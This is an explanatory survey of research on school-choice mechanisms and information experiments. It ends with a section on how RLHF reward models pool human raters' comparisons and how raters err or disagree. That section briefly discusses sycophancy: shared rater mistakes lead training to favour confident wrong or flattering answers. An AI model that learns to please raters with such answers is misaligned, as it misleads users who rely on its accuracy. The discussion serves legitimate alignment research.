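In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) make the separate argument that even fully informed families can rank only the schools that exist. The Parent Advisory Council wanted better programmes in neglected neighbourhoods, so that children wouldn't have to leave their communities for a good school, and no ranking could express that request.

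They also argue that giving individuals what they prefer may not produce a just result for the group. If every child in San Francisco got her first choice, the schools would still be heavily segregated, because families' first choices are segregated. Priority can only raise a child's chance of getting what her family asks for, so it does little for a family that can't use a distant school.

Robertson and Salehi would keep rankings, but suggest that families could also say how much they value things like distance or language programmes, help set the order of priorities, and discuss the system's aims in public. These proposals would give families more of a say, but several would also take more time, which poorer families already lack. The objection also applies less to choice systems that reserve seats for particular groups, because these don't aim only to satisfy preferences.

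### The zone plan

In December 2018 the board voted to redesign the system. It had found that segregation had increased since the system began, although that doesn't prove school choice was the cause. The new policy was supposed to make schools more diverse, keep children closer to home and make assignments more predictable.

To simulate several policies, Allman and colleagues used their model to generate rankings for the 2018–19 applicants, ran Deferred Acceptance with 100 sets of lottery numbers and averaged the results. Two of the policies limited each family's choice to one of nine zones, and one of those two policies also reserved seats for children from different kinds of neighbourhood. A third policy kept citywide choice but gave more priority to disadvantaged neighbourhoods.

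| | Actual 2018–19 match | Zones | Zones with reserved seats | Citywide choice, new priorities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black, Latino and Pacific Islander students in high-poverty schools | 29% | 24% | 11% | 11% |
| Average distance to school (miles) | 1.39 | 1.35 | 1.29 | 1.91 |
| Students given one of their top three programmes | 80% | 64% | 59% | 74% |
| General programmes where admission depended on the lottery | not given | 5% | 9% | 40% |

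A school counts as high-poverty here if its share of low-income students is more than 15% above the district average. Zones alone helped only a little, and most of the improvement came from reserving seats.

The simulated rankings are based on past lists, so they reproduce any inaccuracies in those lists. Strategic ranking seems to be less of a problem. Allman and colleagues got similar results when they re-estimated the model on lists from 2019 and 2020, after the switch to Deferred Acceptance. Either families had not misreported much before the switch, or they kept misreporting in the same way afterwards.

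The board approved a zone policy in December 2020 but never put it into practice. The pandemic, administrative problems and budget deficits delayed it, and SFUSD kept citywide choice for 2026–27 (*April 2025 Update*, 2025).

Lo, Mentzer and colleagues published the final study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 2 November 2026. According to the abstract, reproduced in Roth's *School choice in San Francisco* (2026), they confirmed that zones with reserved seats reduce segregation and keep children close to home but restrict choice. Citywide choice with reserved seats and distance-based priority can reduce segregation further, but is less predictable. No policy was best on every measure.

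### The vote for neighbourhood schools

By then the board had voted 5 to 2, on 13 October 2026, for a different plan, Option C, which guarantees every child a seat near home even if the family misses the deadline. Families could still apply to citywide programmes, such as language immersion and schools that run from kindergarten to eighth grade, but not to other neighbourhood schools. The final vote is due on 13 April 2027, and SFUSD (2026) plans to start with children who enrol for 2028–29.

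The board rejected Option B, which would have guaranteed a neighbourhood seat to families who applied on time and also let them apply anywhere in the city. Maxwell (2026) reports in *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice* that, in a district survey of nearly 3,000 people, 72% said Option B would meet their needs and 48% said the same of Option C.

Supporters of Option C argue that families with more time and resources use citywide choice to seek out stronger schools, while schools in poorer neighbourhoods struggle to fill their classes. Jaime Huling, the board's vice president, said the lottery was driving families away because it was complex and unpredictable. Superintendent Maria Su told KQED that the nearest school should be a good option and that families should be certain of a place there (*SFUSD Moves Closer to Neighborhood-Based Enrollment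 in Historic Vote*, 2026).

Opponents worry most about the southeast of the city, where many families now avoid their local schools. *SFUSD to Replace School Lottery With Neighborhood-Based Enrollment System* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes parents who say that assigning children to those schools won't fix their staffing, literacy or suspension problems. The district promises to invest in neglected schools, but it hasn't yet settled the investment plan, the boundaries or the new tiebreakers. CTIP1 families have the most to lose, since almost all of them currently get their first choice.

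Option C also looks unlikely to reduce segregation. One of the district's early proposals closely resembled Option B, and Allman and colleagues dropped it after simulations showed no improvement in diversity. They also found that zones of four to six schools were generally too small to overcome residential segregation. A single neighbourhood school should do no better unless the district draws its boundaries to reduce segregation.

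SFUSD's *Study Session 1 Recap* (2026) says that assignment rules alone can't easily change diversity. That fits the results for zones without reserved seats, but the other simulations suggest that stronger rules could change diversity considerably. *School Choice and Segregation* (Rothstein, Umosen and Walters, 2026) found in simulations of nearby Oakland that giving low-income students priority at high-income schools could substantially reduce segregation with little effect on how many families stayed in the district.

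### How much was missing information to blame?

Missing information probably explains some of the short lists and much of parents' frustration. It also supports the board's argument that choice favours families with time to spare. But none of these studies measured what families knew, or whether they would have ranked schools differently if they had known more, so the size of the effect is unknown.

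Better information would not have solved most of the other problems. Some schools receive hundreds of applications for a small number of kindergarten seats, so many well-informed families would still be disappointed. Because housing is segregated, many children would still have to travel far to attend an integrated school. Families in the southeast who apply elsewhere often seem to know their local school well enough to reject it.

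Unpredictability also makes missing information more of a burden, because families have to research schools that may not take their child. A family that is happy with a guaranteed seat can stop looking, as it could with a secure school. But Option C removes most of the rest of the student's menu, which a secure school leaves open, so a family that discovers a better school in another neighbourhood usually won't be able to apply there.

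## Does giving families information improve their rankings?

Several research teams have given some families extra information about schools and compared their lists with those of families who didn't get it. Information about what schools are like usually shifts lists towards schools with better results, which probably makes some lists more accurate. Information about admission chances can lead a family to keep looking for schools, but it doesn't show which school the family would prefer. Most families don't visibly respond to either kind of information.

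### Test scores in Charlotte

In the early 2000s, parents in the Charlotte-Mecklenburg district of North Carolina could not easily compare schools. The district's 100-page guide consisted mostly of favourable descriptions written by the schools themselves. Staff at the application centre were told not to say which school was best and to suggest visits instead. The website showed test scores one school at a time. Each child had a guaranteed place at a home school, and parents could list up to three schools, with places at popular schools decided by lottery.

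Hastings and Weinstein (2007), in *Information, School Choice, and Academic Achievement*, first studied a natural experiment. In the summer of 2004, federal law required the district to write to families at 16 schools in poor areas that had missed academic targets two years running. The families received a three-page printout of test scores at every school in the district and a chance to choose again. Parents of 1,092 of the 6,695 children in the study (16%) then asked for a different school. On average, test scores at their new first choice were about half a standard deviation higher than at their first choice in the spring. That is roughly the gap between a student in the middle of the district and one who outscores 69% of the others.

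The same letter told parents that their child's school had missed its targets, and that news alone might have changed some parents' choices. So in 2006 Hastings and Weinstein ran a randomised experiment. Some families' choice forms came with a one-page sheet that listed the schools open to the child in order of test score. Some sheets also gave the odds of admission, based on the previous year.

One part of the experiment covered 6,328 children whose schools were not under federal sanctions. Without a sheet, 31% of parents ranked a school other than their guaranteed one first. The sheet with scores alone raised that share by about 7 percentage points. Both versions of the sheet raised the average test score of the first-choice school by about 0.10 standard deviations. Of the parents who saw a sheet and chose a school other than the guaranteed one, hardly any picked a lower-scoring school.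 The sheets made no detectable difference to families at sanctioned schools, who all received the three-page printout anyway. Having the scores when choosing seems to have mattered more than the layout.

Families with high-scoring schools nearby responded most. In 2004, parents were 9 to 11 percentage points more likely to switch if the schools within five miles scored one standard deviation higher. Parents with only one child in the district also responded more, perhaps because they didn't have to take another child to school. The evidence on race is inconsistent. In 2004, Black parents were more likely than others to switch, but they switched to lower-scoring schools than other parents did. In 2006, the information moved them towards higher-scoring schools more than it moved other parents.

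A higher-scoring school may not be better for a given child, so the children's own results matter. Hastings and Weinstein estimate that attending a school with average scores one standard deviation higher raised a child's own score by about 0.4 standard deviations. The evidence for this is thin. The 2004 estimate comes from 227 children who won or lost a lottery and is only marginally significant. The 2006 estimate is significant only when the analysis accounts for how easily each family could act on the information. Otherwise, it is 0.34 with a standard error of 0.55.

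Even if the estimate is right, the average benefit was small. Families who received a sheet ended up at schools that scored about 0.05 standard deviations higher, which implies a gain of 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 per child. Most of that gain went to the few who switched and got in.

### Lists of high schools in New York

Thirteen-year-olds in New York often choose their high schools with little help from their parents. In a trial published in 2018, Sean Corcoran and colleagues gave students at some of 165 high-poverty middle schools a one-page list of 30 high schools that were within 45 minutes' travel and had graduation rates of at least 70%. A member of the research team taught a lesson at their schools on how to use the list. Students who got the list applied to more of the schools on it, and fewer of them enrolled at schools with graduation rates below 70%. Students with higher test scores moved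 to better schools at a greater rate, so the gap between students didn't shrink.

*When Do Informational Interventions Work?* (Cohodes, Corcoran and colleagues, 2022) reports a follow-up trial in 473 middle schools with more than 115,000 eighth graders. This time the researchers posted the materials to school counsellors, who could choose whether to use them, much as they could with materials from the district. Some schools got a paper list of 26 nearby high schools with graduation rates above 75%, and others got the same list only as a website. A third group got an app that recommended schools based on a student's interests, and a fourth got an introduction to the city's own search engine, School Finder.

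In the control group, 39% of students enrolled at a high school with a graduation rate below 75%. The paper list, the app and the introduction to School Finder each lowered that share by 5 to 6 percentage points, but the website made little difference. In every group, at least 87% of the counsellors who answered questions about their tool said they had shared it, but only 42% of the school pages on the website had five or more visitors.

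Students in the control group could already use School Finder. The trial added only a guided introduction and lesson materials, yet this worked about as well as the app. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from getting students to look at information that was already available. Cohodes and colleagues think the lesson materials may account for as much as half of the effects.

In the trial's control group, 14% of students ranked first a school that had a low graduation rate and was certain to admit them. Under Deferred Acceptance, such a student can't get any other school on her list, so her research on the others is wasted. The three successful tools reduced this share by about 3 percentage points. Some of these students may have misunderstood the rules, and others may not have known about better schools. Some may have sincerely wanted the school they ranked first, in which case their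 choice wasn't a mistake.

Students still learning English responded most to all the tools. The paper list and School Finder did more for students with low test scores than for others. The app did more for white students and for those from better-off families. So far, students who went to schools with higher graduation rates because of the trial have done about as well as the control group.

### When the good schools are full

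Popular schools have limited places, so a trial that informs only some families may overstate the benefit of informing everyone. Part of the gain may come from informed families' children taking places that would otherwise have gone to children in the control group.

In Charlotte, full schools limited how much information helped. Only 36% of the children whose parents chose a non-guaranteed school got into their first choice. As a result, information raised the average score of the school a child attended by only half as much as it raised the score of the school the parents chose. A companion study predicted that giving everyone in the 2006 experiment an information sheet would raise demand for non-guaranteed schools, as measured by applications, by 8 percentage points, but those schools would not have had any more seats.

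New York's paper list partly avoided this problem by including only schools that had recently admitted someone from the same middle school, apart from a few new ones nearby. Students who received the list shifted towards schools that were more successful and more likely to admit them. Most of the 473 middle schools received some kind of help, so the benefits didn't disappear when many students were informed. But the trial compares informed students with uninformed ones, so it can't show how much the whole city gained.

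Ranking schools by test score could even make crowding worse, because it sends everyone to the same schools. In the models of costly learning, other families benefit when students discover that different schools suit them, and a test-score ranking doesn't help students discover this.

### Warning families that they may get nothing

Under a strategy-proof mechanism, a family can safely rank the schools it knows in order of true preference. But it must still decide when to stop looking for more schools, and that decision depends on its chances of admission. In *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice*, Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues (2021) argue that many families stop too early because they are overoptimistic about those chances.

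Suppose a family thinks there is a 5% chance that every school on its list will reject its child, when the true chance is 40%. One more school would take the child half the time and would be 10 units better than the default. Adding it at the bottom of the list seems to be worth

0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25,

but is really worth

0.40 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.

If finding the school takes effort worth 1 unit, the family stops searching when it should continue. Its list may still rank the schools it knows sincerely and accurately.

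Arteaga and colleagues worked with the school choice systems in Chile and in New Haven, Connecticut, to warn applicants whose lists left them at high risk of getting no place. The warnings led 22% of these applicants to add schools, which cut their risk of getting no place by 58%. They also enrolled at schools that raised test scores by 0.10 standard deviations more. Some of the other 78%, who added no schools, may have preferred their default to any other school they could find, in which case a longer list would not have helped them.

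Information about chances of admission can also discourage applications. In Charlotte, families whose sheets gave only test scores listed 24% more schools than the control group, but families who also saw the odds of admission did not list significantly more. A family warned about its whole list has a reason to add schools, while a family that sees poor odds at one school has a reason to leave that school off.

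### Publishing lottery numbers in New York

For a long time, New York kept its lottery numbers secret. Parent groups campaigned for their release, and in February 2022 the city began showing each family its number on MySchools, the application website. One argument for this was that families who knew their number could plan their research better.

A family with a good number can now concentrate on the schools it wants most, and a family with a bad one can avoid wasting visits. But a bad number may also discourage a family from researching schools at all.

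In earlier work, Georgy Artemov favoured telling applicants their priorities before they research schools. His paper with Siqi Pan, *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice*, shows that telling students only part of what the district knows can in theory work better.

In their game, three students choose between two schools in order of priority. School A has one seat and pays 30 Australian dollars. School B has room for everybody and pays each student either 40 or 10, with equal probability and independently of the others. School B is worth 25 on average, so a student who knows nothing more should take A if she can. Before choosing, she can pay to find out what B is worth to her.

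If A is certain to be open to her, learning is worth 5 dollars, because half the time it lets her get 40 dollars instead of 30. If A is already taken, learning is worth nothing, so its value is 5 dollars times the chance that A will be open. That chance rises if the students ahead of her learn, since each then has a 50% chance of preferring B.

| What students know about their priority | Value of learning, if the other students who might choose earlier also learn |
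| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2.92 for everyone |
| Whether they are in the top two or last | 3.75 for the top two, 1.25 for the last |
| Their exact place | 5 for the first, 2.50 for the second, 1.25 for the third |

Suppose learning costs 3 dollars. With no disclosure, nobody learns. With full disclosure, only the first student does. With partial disclosure, each of the top two expects learning to be worth 3.75 dollars, the average of its values for first and second place, so both learn. The second student loses 0.50 dollars, because she pays 3 dollars for information worth 2.50 to her. But she now sometimes leaves A for the last student, who gains 1.25 dollars on average, so the group is 0.75 dollars better off than under full disclosure.

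When all three students face the same cost, partial disclosure has this advantage only if the cost is between 2.50 and 3.75. Otherwise full disclosure does at least as well. Artemov and Pan prove a similar result when there are many students and the number of seats at A is uncertain.

### Full disclosure in the laboratory

Artemov and Pan tested the theory on 180 people at the University of Melbourne. They told 63 participants nothing about their priority, 54 whether they were in the top two, and 63 their exact place. In the main part, participants saw the other two students' learning costs and stated the most they would pay for the information themselves. Artemov and Pan then combined these answers into every possible group of three and calculated what each group would have earned.

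The next table gives the results when all three students faced the same cost. The predictions follow from the rules of the game and assume that as many students learn as the incentives allow. If nobody learns, the group earns 80 dollars.

| Cost of learning | | No disclosure | Partial disclosure | Full disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.80 | Predicted | 87.10 | 87.65 | 87.65 |
| | Observed | 82.88 | 83.53 | 84.77 |
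| 2.60 | Predicted | 84.70 | 86.05 | 84.90 |
| | Observed | 80.39 | 81.02 | 82.54 |
| 3.00 | Predicted | 80.00 | 85.25 | 84.50 |
| | Observed | 79.87 | 80.79 | 81.39 |

Full disclosure came out ahead at all three costs. Artemov and Pan tried 27 combinations of costs, including unequal ones, and full disclosure did significantly better than partial disclosure in 13 and significantly worse in none. The theoretical advantage of partial disclosure is small. With equal costs, it is at most 1.25 dollars per group, while mistakes in the table cost groups 4 to 5 dollars under partial disclosure and 2 to 3 dollars under full disclosure.

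Participants made fewer mistakes when they knew more about their place in the choosing order. In another part of the experiment, computers played the other two students and announced whether they would learn. A participant should have offered more when a student who might choose before her was going to learn. With no disclosure, 19% of participants followed this pattern and 22% did the opposite. The share who followed it was 33% with partial disclosure and 40% with full disclosure.

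Knowing their place in the order didn't help participants predict what other people would do. In all three groups, they correctly guessed how many others would learn 40–44% of the time, compared with the third they would get right by picking at random from the three possible answers. Full disclosure probably helped by leaving them less to work out. For example, the first student could ignore everyone else.

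On average, participants in all three groups offered too little for information, whereas Chen and He's students had offered too much. Practice may explain some of the difference. Artemov and Pan's participants had 15 practice rounds, and they bought too much information at first but less as they went on.

### Errors that remained when chances were stated

In the last part of the experiment, Artemov and Pan told participants the probability that A would be open, so they no longer had to reason about anyone else. Some still chose badly. About 17% offered money to learn what B was worth when they had no chance of getting A, even though the information couldn't affect where they went. With full or partial disclosure, people who responded badly to stated chances also tended to respond badly when they had to work the chances out. With no disclosure, most errors came from misjudging the chances.

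This part always came last, so tiredness or practice may have affected it, and the amounts at stake were small.

In 2024 New York went beyond publishing lottery numbers and introduced a tool that labels a student's chance of an offer from each high school programme as high, medium or low. Families welcomed the help, but some found the categories confusing and worried that they would undermine trust in the predictions. Artemov and Pan consider the concern justified. Their participants saw exact percentages, so the experiment didn't test such labels, but a family has even more to guess when it sees only "medium". They also cite a 2026 experiment by Haeringer and colleagues, in which how admission chances were presented strongly affected the lists people submitted.

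### More accurate lists or more searching?

Participants in the Melbourne experiment almost never chose the wrong school after paying to learn what B was worth to them. Only one of their 27 mistakes came in those cases. Knowing this makes a choice accurate almost automatically, but no district can print it on an information sheet. Families can learn little from a school's average test score about how well the school would suit their child.

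The way information is displayed also affects how parents rank schools. Cohodes and colleagues describe an experiment by Glazerman and colleagues in which parents made hypothetical choices. Parents picked higher-performing schools when the display put those schools first, used icons for quality or gave shorter summaries. If the order of a page can change a ranking, a shift towards higher-scoring schools doesn't by itself show that the ranking has become more accurate. Information also doesn't always lead families to choose higher-rated schools. In a trial by Jon Valant in Milwaukee and Washington, guides to school performance led families to choose higher-rated middle schools but lower-rated high schools.

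The main evidence that information improves accuracy is therefore the uncertain test score gains in Charlotte. The evidence that it affects search is stronger, since the warnings in Chile and New Haven led people to add schools. Families that add schools still need to know which ones are good, so information about admission chances and school quality may work best together. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a review of the field, describes a randomised trial across Chile by Agte and colleagues that combined personal admission chances with information about the quality of nearby schools. Students ended up at higher-quality schools, and the gap between richer and poorer students closed.

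The review also describes a trial in which students from poor families learned how their academic performance compared with that of others. Their choices and placements then matched their abilities more closely, and three years later they were 4 percentage points more likely to have graduated from high school. A description of the schools could not have given them this information about themselves.

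## What does a reward model assume about its raters, and do raters meet it?

A school district uses a family's list only to place that family's own child, whereas a company that trains an AI system pools its raters' comparisons into a single reward model, whose scores affect the answers everybody gets. Training tolerates a good deal of carelessness, because independent mistakes tend to average out. It can't correct a mistake that most raters share, because the labels are the same as they would be if raters had good reason to prefer that answer. Raters often disagree, mostly over matters of taste, but it is harder to find out how often they agree on the wrong answer.

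### From comparisons to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three stages, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes as follows.

1. Developers fine-tune a language model on chosen examples of prompts and responses.
2. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model on the results. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score.
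3. Developers train the language model again so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the stage 1 model.

The usual link between comparisons and scores is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Write *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The model gives the probability that a rater prefers *a* as

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*t*).

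σ is the logistic function. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. With a gap of 1, *a* wins 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2.20, it wins 90%. If a share *p* of raters prefer *a*, the gap is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

The probability that raters prefer one answer to another depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 10 to both scores leaves that probability unchanged, so comparisons fix the scores only up to an added constant, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. A high score therefore doesn't mean that an answer is good. If both answers are wrong, the comparison shows only which one raters liked better.

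Training starts with a reward model that scores answers more or less arbitrarily, and adjusts it to reduce a *loss*. For each comparison, the loss is

−ln σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)).

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) uses the same loss, summed over all comparisons. The loss on each comparison is small when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one, and large when it scores much lower. Suppose 90% of raters choose *a* and 10% choose *b*, and call *a*'s score minus *b*'s the gap. The average loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0 and falls to its minimum of 0.33 at a gap of 2.20. At a gap of 5 it is back up to 0.51, because the loss on the 10% who chose *b* is then very large. Training therefore pushes the gap towards the value that reproduces the raters' split.

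In stage 3, the score replaces the raters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the exact solution to the training problem, which real training only approximates. This solution multiplies the original probability of each answer *y* by *e*^(β*r*(*y*)) and rescales the results to add up to one. The number β is larger when the penalty for change is weaker. If a language model at first gives *a* and *b* equally often, and *a* scores 2.20 higher, then *a*'s share rises to 90% when β is 1 and to 99% when β is 2. Developers can instead leave the language model unchanged, draw several answers to each prompt and return the one with the highest score. Both methods make the higher-scoring answer more common, so scoring the worse answer higher does much more harm than getting the size of the gap wrong.

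The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer has one score that holds for every rater, and that any other variation in raters' choices is due to chance. It is as if each rater added random noise to both scores and picked the larger total. The odds must also multiply, so if raters prefer *a* to *b* at odds of 3 to 1, and *b* to *c* at 2 to 1, they must prefer *a* to *c* at 6 to 1. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) spell out a further assumption that developers mostly leave unstated: each label is a random draw from the population's true preferences. None of these assumptions requires the preferred answer to be correct.

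### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

Suppose 90% of raters would prefer the better of two answers if they all judged carefully, but 20% of the labels then flip at random. The better answer still gets

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

of the labels. The score gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05 but keeps its sign, as it would for any flip rate below one half. Liu and colleagues model carelessness as a coin toss, and raters who toss a coin on 40% of comparisons produce exactly this result. The example isn't extreme, since they cite reports of more than 20% noise in many datasets.

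Suppose instead that every rater is careful, but 70% prefer a confident wrong answer because they can't see what is wrong with it. The gap is then 0.85 in favour of the wrong answer. The next table shows that collecting more labels makes a majority for the better answer more likely in the first case and less likely in the second.

| Labels collected | Random flips (each label favours the better answer 74% of the time) | Shared mistake (30% of the time) |
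| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 74% | 30% |
| 5 | 89% | 16% |
| 25 | 99.5% | 2% |

Developers rarely collect 25 labels for one pair. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the major public preference datasets either had one rater per item or merged several ratings into one label. Most of the averaging therefore happens across similar comparisons, as the reward model learns what the chosen answers have in common. This corrects for a mistake one rater makes on one proof, but it doesn't help if raters generally favour proofs that look tidy.

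Random mistakes are still a problem because they can look like real disagreement. A 74% majority for *a* could come from careless raters who nearly all prefer *a*, or from careful raters of whom 26% prefer *b*. Fang and colleagues point out that the standard model can represent disagreement only as a smaller reward gap, so it treats the two cases alike.

Averaging across raters doesn't remove errors that are biased in the same direction, even if the raters work independently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that long spells of distressing work, such as labelling harmful content, might shift what many raters reward in the same way. They offer this as a hypothesis and have no data on raters' states of mind.

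A shared bias is also harmless in a comparison if it applies equally to both answers. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks, gave supportive messages higher average ratings than trained experts did on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy. A rater who is equally generous to every message still picks the same winner from a pair. But the crowd's ratings also agreed poorly with the experts', which is more of a concern for reward models because the two groups would probably often pick different winners.

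### How a rater's position differs from a family's

Neither Deferred Acceptance nor the Bradley-Terry model includes a check on whether people knew enough to make the reports it uses. In most other ways, the situations of raters and families differ.

| | Family under Deferred Acceptance | Rater comparing answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who lives with the result | The family's own child | Mostly other people, who use the AI system later |
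| Scarcity | Seats are limited and priorities ration them | None, since any number of people can get the same answer |
| Use of the report | Each list places one child | All the labels together produce one set of scores |
| Is an honest report safe? | Yes, whatever other families report | No theorem says so |
| Reason to learn about the options | A better choice from the child's own menu | None from the scores themselves |

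Answers aren't scarce, so one rater can't take another's favorite, and raters don't face the problem that Deferred Acceptance solves. They also can't suffer from a curse of acceptance, in which someone gets an option because better-informed people turned it down. Raters may still misreport for other reasons, such as guessing what their employer wants to hear.

A rater has less reason to learn about the options she compares than a family has to learn about schools. Even a family with poor chances at a school might one day send a child there. But a rater who spends an hour checking a proof, when a guess would take a minute, gets nothing from the reward model for the extra 59 minutes. Only her pay, her employer's checks or her own conscience can make the hour worthwhile.

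People who vote on public comparison websites are a partial exception. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users ask two anonymous language models their own questions and vote for the better answer. They care about the question and know what they meant by it. But they vote after reading both answers, so voting carefully doesn't get them a better answer.

Differences of taste become a problem when a standard reward model pools its raters' comparisons. If half of raters like long answers and half like short ones, the model scores the two kinds about equally, which matches no rater's preference. Deferred Acceptance avoids this problem because it gives each family the school on its menu that the family ranks highest. Two families who disagree about which school is better can both be right about their own children.

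The last difference is that strategy-proofness is a theorem about a mechanism, while the idea that a label is a draw from true preferences is an assumption about people. Liu and colleagues treat that assumption as something a company should test. Even if raters pass the test, the scores can be wrong. If 70% of people sincerely prefer the wrong answer after reading both, their labels satisfy the assumption exactly, just as families can sincerely rank a school first because of a false rumour.

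### How much raters disagree

Raters also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time if they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the result suggests that many slight preferences are close to noise.

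The best data on differences between raters come from MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons of answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair. Miranda and colleagues, who created the dataset, assumed that raters within each group would not vary. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) shows that this is false, since the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items.

This makes it hard to say what the experts preferred, because the answer depends on how ties are broken. Depending on the rule, experts and crowdworkers named opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of items. Jha therefore focuses on the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these items, counting a tie as a verdict, and named opposite winners on 9.2%.

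It would be easy to read the 9.2% as the effect of expertise, but it could arise without any. Suppose all four raters come from the same pool and each independently picks the more popular answer 80% of the time. Among the items where each pair of raters agrees, the two pairs will still name opposite winners in

2 × 0.8² × 0.2² / (0.8² + 0.2²)² = 11%

of cases. Jha's second dataset points the same way. On 246 items from MT-Bench, a test of chat models, the test's own authors and a group of recruited experts gave different verdicts on 30.5% and opposite winners on 8.5%. Two expert groups thus differed about as much as experts and crowdworkers did. Jha shows clearly that the choice of raters changes many individual labels, but says less about whether experts judge better.

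The ranking of the six language models was the same whichever group's labels Jha used, but that was partly luck. Switching groups typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points, and two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates a 28% chance that at least one of six models would change places. With ten models spread over the same range, the chance rises to 86%, and with twenty a change is nearly certain.

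Jha suspects that reward models inherit the disagreement over individual items, because they train on individual labels, but did not test this. Some of the disagreement should cancel because a reward model also pools many items, but consistent differences between the crowd and the experts would remain. Jha did test three language models used as automatic judges, and all three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. The agreement a developer reports between an automatic judge and humans therefore depends on which humans the developer hired.

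### Taste, and things raters cannot judge

If one rater wants a short recipe and another wants a long one, their disagreement resembles a case of private values. Both labels can be accurate, and learning more about the recipes won't make the raters agree. A disagreement about whether a proof works is closer to interdependent values, because what one rater knows about the proof is relevant to the other. At least one of them has given a sincere but inaccurate label, and would change her mind if she understood the proof fully.

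Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tried to separate the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, another dataset with several raters per item. Raters' preferences clearly diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded what seemed to have divided the raters. The main causes are listed below, and a disagreement could have more than one.

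| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| An unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How much expertise the answer assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In MultiPref, raters also often disagreed about whether to refuse a request and how to word the refusal. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects raters' individual preferences, and that developers are wrong to treat it as noise.

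Their evidence supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that raters are mostly able to judge. An error causes disagreement only if some raters notice it and others don't. If everybody misses a mistake in a proof, the labels agree and the pair never enters the sample. Counting disagreements can therefore show that tastes differ, but it misses the shared mistakes that do the most damage. For the same reason, a high rate of agreement doesn't show that raters judged correctly.

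Standard training also loses much of the information in raters' disagreement. If 60% of raters prefer *a*, training on all their labels should give a reward gap of 0.41. If the developer first reduces the labels to a majority vote, the data look the same as if everyone had preferred *a*. Zhang and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry models gave similar reward gaps to divided and near-unanimous pairs, even when trained on every rater's label.

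Researchers need questions that raters can get wrong to see inability directly. Summaries are a good test because anybody can check them against the article. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) examines a dataset in which experts and crowdworkers rated the same summaries, and the two groups' ratings were almost uncorrelated. One language model's ratings correlated at 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The experts' ratings separated good summarising systems from bad ones, while the crowdworkers' ratings depended mainly on which article the summary was about.

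*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) looks at whether summaries contradict their source, a judgment that depends little on taste. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the crowd's agreement with experts was −0.35, while that of Gemma 3, a language model, was 0.65. Some of this gap comes from how people used the rating scale, because the crowd's most common rating was 4 for every quality they judged. The rest could equally come from lack of effort or lack of skill. Developers who want better labels need to know which, because supervision would help with effort and training with skill.

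There is less evidence on ordinary conversations. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked the facts in 50 conversations that users had rated. Only 12 responses made factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error, usually a plausible one such as a slightly wrong number. Users did not always notice the errors, and two picked the option with the most mistakes. Another dismissed correct answers about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of how people judge a chatbot's medical advice, participants mostly accepted accurate advice, but in some scenarios many also agreed with inaccurate advice.

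These samples are too small to show how often raters miss errors, but they show that raters miss some even in everyday facts that can be checked with a search. Raters presumably miss more when they judge a long proof or claims about an unfamiliar drug.

### Length, polish and citations

Raters do respond to accuracy. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) models more than 115,000 votes from Arena, using a language model to score each answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 10. Users valued accuracy more than any other attribute, although they differed widely in how much weight they gave it. The scores are estimates, however, and users may be best at spotting the errors that a language model also spots.

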